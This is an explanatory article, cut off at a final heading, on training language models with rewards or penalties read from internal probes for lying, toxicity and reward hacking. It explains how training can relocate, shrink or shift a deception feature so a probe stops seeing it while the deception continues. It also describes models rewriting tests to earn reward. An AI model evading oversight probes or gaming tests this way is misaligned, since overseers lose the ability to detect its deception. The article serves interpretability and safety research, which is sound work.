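# Training Objectives That Reward or Penalize Learned Internal Features

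## What it means to reward or penalize an internal feature

Engineers usually train a neural network on its outputs, adjusting its weights to shrink the difference between what it produced and what they wanted. A smaller family of methods also measures a property of the network's internal state, such as whether a language model is currently stating something false, and adds that measurement to the training objective as a reward or a penalty. Because the internal state is learned rather than designed, the property has no known location before training starts, and its location may shift as training continues. For the same reason, penalizing the measurement may change the measurement without changing the property.

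### Activations, features and probes

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a vector of constants b and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, which gives h = σ(Wx + b). The vector h is the layer's activation for that input, and each entry belongs to one hidden unit. In a language model, h has hundreds or thousands of entries, and each layer produces a separate h for every word or piece of a word. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that someone can read from h.

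*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) takes its definition of lying from an earlier benchmark called Liars' Bench. Under this definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. For example, a model lies if it answers "Canberra" every time a user plainly asks for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when its instructions tell it to mislead. A model that answers "Sydney" under all conditions is wrong but not lying. The feature of interest is a relation between the model's present statement and what it would otherwise assert, and the hope is that h carries some trace of this relation.

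A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that turns such a trace into a number. As the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes, people collect activations, label each one "false" or "true", and fit the probe to the labels while the model stays frozen. The result is a formula p = s(w·h + c), where w holds one weight for each entry of h, c is a constant, and s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p, called the probe score, is the probability the probe assigns to the feature being present. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fitted probes of this kind for Chinese models that give false answers on censored subjects. Its training pairs contained the same assistant reply word for word and differed only in the user's turn, so the wording of the reply could not reveal the label.

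A high score on test data shows that h contains information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, call for changing the representation and checking whether behavior changes systematically with it. The label can also be misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which models were explicitly told to deceive and the probes tracked the instructed output instead of the truth. Such a probe would be of little use for penalizing lies, even if it scored well on ordinary true and false sentences.

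The loss is a number that increases as the network's output gets further from the target. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each training step adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a reward, a score for a complete output, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

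An internal objective adds the probe score to one of these:

- L = L_task + λp, where the probe score raises the loss;
- R = R_task − λp, where it lowers the reward.

The constant λ sets how much the probe score counts. With λ = 0.5, a pleasing lie with a task reward of 1.0 and a probe score of 0.88 gets a total of 0.56. A less pleasing honest answer with a task reward of 0.8 and a probe score of 0.05 gets 0.775, so training favors the honest answer. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) notes that putting the probe score in the loss sends the gradient through the probe, which gives a strong signal about how to break it, while putting the score in the reward gives the model no gradient through the probe.

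### Why anyone would want such an objective

Some of the properties people want in a model are internal. Nanda's two examples are whether the model did something for the right reasons and whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was training or watching it. Two models could write identical text and still differ in these ways.

*The Geometry of Lies* examines the reply "I do not know," which is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so nobody can identify the lie from the words alone. To measure knowledge without labeled lies, the study compared questions whose answers the model knew with questions whose answers nobody can know. The resulting direction in activation space separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third. Directions built from contrasting personas did much worse. They responded more to wording than to knowledge,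 and at the middle layer of a Llama model they scored within the range of random directions.

The other motive is cost. Checking the factual claims in a long answer takes a judge model with web search, and an answer may contain many claims. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimate that their probe-based reward is about 90 times cheaper per rewarded correction than the judge that supplied its labels. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained against probes for toxic text, which is easy to spot in outputs. They expected larger gains for deception and for reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend), where checks on outputs fail, but they did not test this.

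How much really hides inside, though? Less than people often suppose, at least in the one setting where Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured it carefully. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did; the other half contained a single corrupting edit. The model answered YES 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. A linear probe on its activations, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, reached an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.)

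The knowledge that seems concealed here also shows up in the model's output scores. The researchers compared the raw scores that the model gave to YES and NO before choosing between them, and the gap between those scores ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89 without a probe. The model favored YES for all the conclusions, but more strongly for valid ones than for corrupted ones. Shifting the threshold for answering YES raised accuracy to 81 percent. In the 8B model of the same family, the probe added only 0.008 to the AUC.

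Anyone who proposes to train on internals should have to make that comparison first. It doesn't settle the case of lying, because this model had a badly placed threshold and no incentive to hide anything. The identically worded denials are closer to what proponents care about, and the evidence for those comes from three models, one of them marginal.

### Why no rule can name the unit in advance

A penalty rule such as "lower the reward whenever unit 2 of layer 10 is active" fails if it is written before training, because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose network A has a layer of three hidden units, and its output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. If network B has the same units in a different order, each with its original incoming and outgoing weights, both networks produce the same output.

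| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 × 2 | 0.9 × (−1) | 0.3 × 4 | 0.5 |
| Network B | 0.9 × (−1) | 0.3 × 4 | 0.1 × 2 | 0.5 |

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the two networks give the same output for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. Suppose the unit with activation 0.9 signals a false statement. A probe fitted to network A, with weight 5 on unit 2, weight 0 elsewhere and a constant of −2.5, computes 5 × 0.9 − 2.5 = 2 and returns a score of 0.88. The same probe applied to network B computes 5 × 0.3 − 2.5 = −1 and returns 0.27, so it misses the false statement even though B computes the same function as A.

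A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three units, 3,628,800 for ten, and a 2,568-digit number for a thousand. The counts for each layer multiply, so a plain feedforward network with hidden widths n₁ to n_L has at least n₁! × … × n_L! equivalent orderings, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026).

Chance, rather than the task or the data, determines which of these layouts a network learns. Training starts from random weights, drawn from the same distribution for every unit in a layer. If two runs use the same data in the same order, but the second starts with the weights of two units exchanged, every training step in one mirrors the step in the other, and the finished networks differ only by that exchange. The two starting points are equally likely, so the two finished layouts are too.

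Reordering is the simplest of several changes that leave a network's function the same. If the nonlinearity is a ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails for some other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid. Where it works, a rule also cannot fix a cutoff in advance, because "above 0.5" would mean different things in two networks that behave alike. Zhao and colleagues show that, inside a language model's attention mechanism, any invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of one set of vectors (the queries) as long as a matching change to another set (the keys) undoes the mixing, so there is a continuum of equivalent layouts. A feature also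 often spreads over many units, so the rule would have to name a whole vector w instead of a single index.

### What goes wrong with the penalty

An untrained model has no features for a probe to detect, since its random weights encode no difference between honest and false statements. Researchers usually get around this by starting with a model that has already learned the relevant concepts. Prasad and colleagues, for example, fitted their probes to a trained language model, Gemma-3-12B, and only then started to train on the probes' readings.

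Starting late leaves two other problems. The first is drift, in which further training moves the feature even without any pressure on the probe score, so the probe reads the wrong place. The second is that the penalty itself may change the feature, because it favors any weight change that lowers p. Making the model truthful is one such change. Another is relocation, in which the encoding changes so that the score falls while the model keeps using the feature. The table above shows an extreme example, where going from network A to network B lowers the probe score from 0.88 to 0.27 without changing any output.

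This last danger is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Before anyone trains on the probe, low scores and honest statements go together because nothing has acted on the scores separately from the honesty. Training then selects for low scores, however they come about. If the probe misses 5 of every 100 false statements, the model can lower its average score by making fewer false statements or by making more of the kind the probe misses. Which of these happens depends on which change the training reaches more easily.

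Nanda argues that the law's generality is a reason to do the research. He points out that all training optimizes some proxy for what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies in the outputs but forbid them in the activations. He adds that where the model has an acceptable alternative, a penalty only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt. A critic in the discussion under his essay replied that after training on behavior, an auditor can still check the model's internals using a measure that the training did not optimize against, whereas after training on the internals, a clean reading may mean either a clean model or an obfuscated one. Nanda agrees that this is the strongest concern, though he doubts that the available internal checks are good enough yet to be worth protecting regardless of what is given up.

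### The genome has the same problem

A version of this problem arises in evolution. Natural selection presumably helped shape how people respond to a friend's distress, but the genome cannot specify which neurons of the cortex will come to encode "my friend is in distress", because people learn that concept, and who their friends are, after birth. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay on behavior genetics, compared some 25,000 genes with some 100 trillion synapses, or about four billion synapses per gene.

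Engineers cannot write, before training, an algorithm that finds a network's learned concept of a tree. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, argued that for the same reason the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, and so cannot directly make anyone afraid of it. He made an exception for the senses, because cells in the retina sit at predictable places and a hardwired circuit could detect a cute face from their signals and trigger a reward.

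Turner pointed to people blind from birth as evidence against the idea that an innate circuit could find concepts by looking in roughly the same relative positions in every brain. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about other people.

A commenter under the post offered a better objection. The genome could store the equivalent of a few pictures of trees, wait until the brain had learned, and then connect to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. This is essentially a probe, because it uses labeled examples to find the neuron after learning, so the genome doesn't have to specify the neuron's location in advance. Turner granted that such schemes could exist but thought them improbable. His estimate of the probability that the genome reaches several interesting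 mental events varied between 3 and 8 percent during 2022. He raised it to 30 percent in October 2024, after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that seems able to steer what a network learns into chosen regions.

All of these figures are one person's judgment, and no experiment supports them. The argument is strong against the idea that the genome specifies a learned feature's location in advance, but much weaker against the idea that it provides a way to find the feature later. Other commenters proposed ways to find it using innate teaching signals, which genetically specified circuits send to learned circuits to correct their predictions. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope expected the genome to use some indirect method, and thought engineers could use similar methods to guide the values an AI system learns.

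## How a feature is located and how it moves during training

Engineers locate a feature roughly the way that commenter imagined for the genome. The location applies to one version of the model, and each further training step produces another.

### Fitting a probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz gave toxic comments from a public dataset to Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training, and had it write replies of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply to get one vector h. A separate text classifier labeled each reply as toxic or not, and they fitted each probe to 500 of these labeled vectors.

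*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the activation at the final token instead of averaging over tokens, because the activation at each position in a language model depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole statement.

To choose a layer, Wehner and Fritz fitted a probe at each one and kept layer 20, which had the highest AUC on separate validation examples. The best layer can depend heavily on the sample. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, selected a layer for detecting harmful requests eight times, each time on a different subset of about seven-eighths of the same 450 prompts. The selected layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B.

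There are two common ways to fit the probe itself. The simpler one subtracts the average activation of the examples without the feature from the average of those with it:

v = mean(h with the feature) − mean(h without it), score = v·h / ‖v‖

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this formula to find where models represent that someone is testing them. Their contrast data, labeled examples that differ in the feature and little else, consisted of 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the resulting direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models they studied.

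The other method is logistic regression, which chooses the w and c of the probe formula p = s(w·h + c), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to minimize a loss over the labeled examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A false statement that gets a probe score of 0.88 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that gets 0.27 adds 1.31. Logistic regression can give less weight to noisy entries of h, which a difference of means cannot do. But it has one weight for each entry, or 4,096 weights for 450 prompts in Tsatsos's Llama probe, so it can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. With little data, the extra flexibility may help very little. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the difference of means came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression trained on 50 examples.

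A yes-or-no verdict also needs a cutoff. Wehner and Fritz used 50 further examples to find the most accurate one. Such cutoffs transfer poorly to other datasets. Tsatsos set one that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the dataset he had trained on, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A penalty of the form λp has no cutoff, but it has the same problem because the size of p also shifts with the data.

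The final step is a test on new examples, which should differ in kind from the training examples. XSTest pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with others such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt missing from its training data. His probes for four base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93.

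### What a high score leaves open

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the feature. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text of the prompts alone. It scored 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, where the benign prompts also sound harmful, it scored 0.64 and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, so the weakest probe gained only 0.03 from using activations. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they were responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. In a monitor this causes false alarms, but in a training objective it would teach the model to avoid alarming words.

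A probe can also succeed by memorizing. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a test for this, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe reads a word's part of speech. It may have picked up the word's grammatical role, or it may only have learned that "walk" tends to be a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the control in two steps. It assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A new probe learns these nonsense labels, and the comparison gives a number called selectivity:

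selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference assumes that activations hold no information about the random labels, which is doubtful because an activation that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its random label. A good score on random labels therefore need not come from the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that scored about 94 percent on real parts of speech and 74 percent on random ones. It was the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

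More recent work designs controls to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early positions in the reasoning worked more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The probes trained on the original labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. A lie probe would need a similar control for topic or tone.

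Another baseline replaces the trained network with a random one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations on true and false statements about animals. On unseen statements, the probes had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights.

A probe can read a good deal about individual words from an untrained network, because random weights still turn different words into different activations. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features in the first two layers of a small model were present from its random initialization. A probe for toxicity would benefit more from this information about words than a probe for truth, since toxicity has its own vocabulary, while truth depends on how words combine and on facts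 about the world.

### Telling movement from loss

Three measurements show how further training has affected a feature: the cosine between the old probe's direction and that of a probe refitted to the changed model, the old probe's AUC on the new activations, and the refitted probe's AUC.

A small calculation, which Tsatsos also uses, connects the three. Suppose the scores of the two classes form two bell curves of equal width, with means d widths apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean d and width √2, so

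AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 3 gives Φ(2.12), or about 0.98.

Suppose further training rotates the feature's direction by an angle θ, and the noise is equally large in all directions. The old probe still measures along the old direction, where the noise is unchanged but the distance between the means has shrunk to 3 cos θ. At 60 degrees, the separation is 1.5 and the AUC is about 0.86. At 90 degrees, the separation is zero and the old probe does no better than chance, although the model encodes the feature as clearly as before.

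| What happened to the feature | Cosine | Old probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Turned 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Turned 60 degrees | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Turned 90 degrees | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Faded to half its separation in place | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If an old probe's score has dropped to 0.86, the feature may have moved or faded, and refitting the probe can distinguish the two.

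In principle, the cosine between two probes' weight vectors can show how far a feature has drifted during training, but in practice it is noisy. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to the same model, each on a different set of 500 examples, and the average cosine between their weight vectors was 0.25. That corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees with no drift, because in a space with this many dimensions, many directions separate the classes about equally well. Anyone who reports a cosine as evidence of drift should first report the cosine between two probes of the same model.

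Differences of means change less during training than the weight vectors of fitted probes. Tsatsos compared base models with their successors trained on a stronger model's reasoning and found cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 for the differences of means, but only 0.67 to 0.77 for the probes' weight vectors. He divided each entry of h by its standard deviation in the base model, because a few entries with enormous values otherwise dominate the result. Without that step, the cosine for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts.

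Refitted probes have their own sampling error. In one run, Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma, without using a probe, to prefer replies that a text classifier judged less toxic. Afterwards, two held-out probes fitted before the run had an AUC of 0.87, while refitted ones had 0.77. A refitted probe should do at least as well as an old one. The most likely explanation for the lower score is a shortage of positive examples, since toxic replies had fallen from 23 to 11 percent, and the experiment used only one random seed. When they instead used ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, the held-out and refitted probes had nearly identical AUCs, 0.957 and 0.958.

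### When features form

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ge and colleagues followed features through 32 saved snapshots of the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models. They used a crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features for all the snapshots, with a separate direction for each feature in each snapshot. The length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present. As a check, they fitted ordinary probes to each snapshot, and the probes' errors fell as the directions grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

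Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the model was mainly learning how often words and pairs of words occur. Feature directions from before and after this point were nearly at right angles (fourth row of the table), so a probe fitted at step 500 would have been useless by step 2,000. After about step 1,000, the directions changed slowly and most features lasted. Simple features formed first. Those that respond to the preceding word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognize a repeated sequence mostly appeared between 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 features, complexity as rated by a language model correlated modestly (0.31) with the time of peak strength.

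A model's internals can keep changing after it has learned to perform a task well. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested whether models make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, out of 286 billion. OLMo-1B's accuracy leveled off at around 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. Individual features could also lose and regain importance. One Pythia-1B feature that detects the word "man" contributed to agreement at 1 billion tokens, contributed almost nothing at 4 billion and mattered again at the end of training.

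Truth is the feature that matters most for penalizing lies. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model trained only to predict text learns to encode truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if they were independent. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next sentence better.

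One test of the idea used a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model can therefore predict the second attribute better by tracking whether the first was correct. With many possible attributes, the improvement approaches the entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The network memorized the facts within a few steps, but a linear direction separating true from false appeared only much later. The direction comes from comparing the attribute the network recalls with the one it has just read, so the network must memorize the facts first. In this toy setup "true" means only "usual in the training data", so it is an open question how far this account applies to lies in a large model.

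Most proposals for language models therefore start after pretraining, both because an untrained model lacks features and because features move during training. A penalty applied at step 500 would soon target the wrong direction, and one applied while the concept was forming could interfere with its formation. Repeated refitting might track the movement, but every refit needs labels, and a model can't provide examples of its own lies before it can answer questions. It is easier to start from a finished pretrained model, since these are freely available.

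### From a base model to its successors

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on narrower data. Tsatsos applied the probes for harmful requests from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning text from a stronger model.

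The difference-of-means direction for harmfulness turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03 and sometimes rose. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Directions for 38 labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by comparable amounts under distillation, so the turning was not specific to harmfulness.

The old probes did better on the distilled models than the formula predicts. In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the direction had turned by 35 degrees, and a probe fitted directly to that model reached an AUC of 0.881. From these values, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.83 for the old probe, which actually scored 0.875. The formula assumes equal noise in all directions, whereas real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Some of the turn probably went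 into directions that the probe does not measure. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory, and it did not hold consistently for the chat models.

Although the AUC stayed steady, the same probes flagged more harmless text after distillation. At the default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign but alarming prompts in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled ones. AUC doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on the order of the scores. A penalty depends on their size, so using such a probe as a penalty would penalize the model more for harmless text.

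Most of the change in a feature's direction seems to happen early in fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues compared four published stages of the OLMo 3 models: the base model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and a reasoning stage. The direction representing being under evaluation had a cosine similarity of only 0.72 (7B model) or 0.83 (32B model) between the base and the later stages, but at least 0.998 among the three later stages. The AUC also rose after supervised fine-tuning and then held steady. A probe used for a penalty in a later stage is therefore better fitted after supervised fine-tuning than before it. The researchers also tested steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. Its effect on how often the model mentioned being tested kept growing from stage to stage, even though the direction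 and the AUC barely changed after supervised fine-tuning.

Probes for a model's knowledge also transfer between versions of the model. Aryan Shrivastava and Ari Holtzman, in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), fitted probes to base models' answers and applied them to instruction-tuned versions that normally refuse the same questions. For many attributes, the probes predicted the answers the tuned models gave when their refusals were bypassed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) relies on the same kind of transfer to track beliefs through later checkpoints, using truth probes fitted to an unmodified model. It keeps only layers where the probe's AUC on its training data is at least 0.95, and checks that the probes generalize before applying them to other checkpoints.

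Refusal is a less encouraging case. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on base models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The base dictionaries reconstructed chat models' activations only 7 to 8 percent worse, so they were still usable, but their entries became active on different inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 entries that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model. A refusal direction built from the chat model's entries controlled refusal, and removing it lowered the safety score from 1.0 to about 0.1. Removing one built from the base model's entries lowered the score only to about 0.7, and adding it to harmless requests almost never caused a refusal. A probe for refusal fitted before instruction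 tuning could therefore track the wrong direction, because the behavior did not exist yet.

Reinforcement learning is the most relevant comparison for internal rewards, but the evidence from it is limited. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied the base probes to four models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002. He declined to draw a conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, because the models had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. None of this training rewarded the models for a lower probe score.

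## How a readout changes the weights, and why a feature can relocate

The training runs described so far moved features without putting pressure on the probe score. An internal objective does put pressure on it, and the effect depends on how the score is used in training. Engineers can add the score to the loss, subtract it from a reward, or use it only to choose training data. They can apply the probe to the activations of either the model in training or a frozen copy (an earlier version whose weights no longer change).

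### Through the loss

In this section c stands for a concept, so the probe's constant becomes b and its formula p = s(w·h + b). With the loss L = L_task + λp, the chain rule gives the gradient in h. The derivative of s(z) is s(z)(1 − s(z)), which equals p(1 − p), and the derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is w. Therefore

∇ₕ(λp) = λp(1 − p)w.

Backpropagation carries this vector back through the layers to the weights that produced h. Each step pushes h down only along the direction the probe reads. The push is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the most confident detections change the weights least. Penalizing −log(1 − p) instead of p fixes this by replacing the factor p(1 − p) with p, which is largest for confident detections.

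In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments using the λp form with λ = 1, passing the gradient through a frozen probe. They had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn the information in unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. Because the comments are fixed, the probe's score can fall only if the model represents the same text differently. The hope is that this change also makes the model's own writing less toxic.

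This route requires reading the activations of the model being trained. A frozen copy's activations on a fixed text do not depend on the weights being trained, so the gradient of p with respect to those weights would be zero.

### Through the reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y. If the total reward is R_task − λp, the exact gradient of its expected value has two parts:

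∇E[R_task − λp] = E[(R_task − λp)∇log π(y)] − λE[∇p]

The first part changes which answers the model writes. The second changes how the model represents an answer it has already written, and is the same gradient as in the loss route. Reinforcement learning with a probe score omits the second part and treats each answer's p as a constant. For fixed weights, the text determines h, so two answers to the same prompt can get different probe scores only if their words differ. The activations still shift as the weights change, but no term in the update pushes them toward a lower p on the same text.

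In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) read the trained model's own activations in this way. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let the models overwrite the function that tests their code. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, so rewriting the tests earns the same reward as solving the problem. They trained with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more probable.

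They apply their penalty before that conversion. They project each attempt's activation onto a difference-of-means direction for "shortcut", which they computed from 60 pairs of ordinary sentences with no code. They convert the projections into standard scores z within the group and subtract α·max(z, 0) from the reward, with α = 2. The penalty is one-sided so that pushing a projection below the group average earns no bonus.

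Suppose a group contains two attempts that rewrite the tests (z = 1), one honest solution and one honest failure (both z = −1). Without the penalty, the two hacks and the solution each have an advantage of 0.58. With it, the hacks' advantage drops to −0.23 and the solution's rises to 1.61. If a second failure replaces the solution, the penalized hacks earn 1.5 and the failures 0.5. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation then gives the hacks an advantage of 1, the same as without the penalty. Wu and Tang also tried a multiplicative penalty, which multiplies the reward by 1 − α·s(z) whenever z is positive. In this example, it changes the hacks' reward from 3.5 to −1.6, well below a failure's. It would also eliminate the reward of any honest solution that scored slightly above its group's average.

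The reward route also works with a frozen copy of the model. Prasad and colleagues took their reward from the base model's activations, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted its reward probe to a frozen model with only 450 training responses. Because a frozen copy processes only the finished text, re-encoding a feature inside the trained model cannot lower the score unless it also changes the words. However, the score no longer describes the trained model's own state.

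A comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that conventional reward models are already close to linear probes on a network's last layer, and that using them doesn't seem to have harmed interpretability much. But such a reward model is usually a separate network, so the precedent supports reading the internals of a frozen copy more than those of the model being trained.

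### Through the choice of data

Wehner and Fritz also tried a method that needs the probe only before training starts. For each of 10,000 prompts, the base model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, y⁺, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one, y⁻. They then trained the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is

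−log s(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π₀ is the base model's probability and β was 0.1. The probe score appears nowhere in this formula. A pair scored 0.49 and 0.51 counts as much as a pair scored 0.01 and 0.99, and the probe reads only the model as it stood before the first update, which amounts to a frozen copy.

The probe's systematic errors still affect training. If the probe underrates sarcasm, sarcastic replies win their pairs and the model learns sarcasm. But training cannot expose new errors, because the probe doesn't score replies from the updated model. Generating and scoring fresh replies after every round would make that possible again.

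### A toy model with two coordinates

Let c be 1 when a model is about to deceive and 0 otherwise, and let the output y be 1 when it deceives. The layer has two entries, h = (c, 0), and the output weights are (1, 0), so y = c. The probe has w = (2, 0) and b = −1. For c = 1, its score is s(1) = 0.73, and the gradient of the penalty is 0.73 × 0.27 × 2λ = 0.39λ along the first coordinate and zero along the second.

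| Arrangement | h | Output | y | Score for c = 1 | Score for c = 0 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (c, 0) | h₁ | c | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Moved | (0, c) | h₂ | c | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Shrunk | (0.1c, 0) | 10h₁ | c | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Shifted | (c − 1, 0) | h₁ + 1 | c | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Deleted | (0, 0) | h₁ | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

Only the deleted version has stopped deceiving. The moved version has identical scores to the deleted one but still deceives as often as before. In the shrunk and shifted versions, the penalty has fallen by more than half but the AUC is still perfect, so checking only the AUC would not reveal a problem.

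To keep training from damaging the model, developers often add a penalty on changes in its output distribution, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This penalty cannot by itself prevent relocation. The moved, shrunk and shifted versions have the same outputs as the original, so their KL divergence is zero, and each lowers the loss by between 0.42λ and 0.46λ. Deletion lowers the rest of the loss by the same amount but changes the output, so it alone incurs the KL penalty. In this model, the KL penalty therefore favors relocation over honesty. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports a result similar to the shifted case in real models. Under a KL penalty and a frozen probe, activations moved across the probe's fixed boundary while harmfulness stayed linearly readable.

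### How general the freedom is

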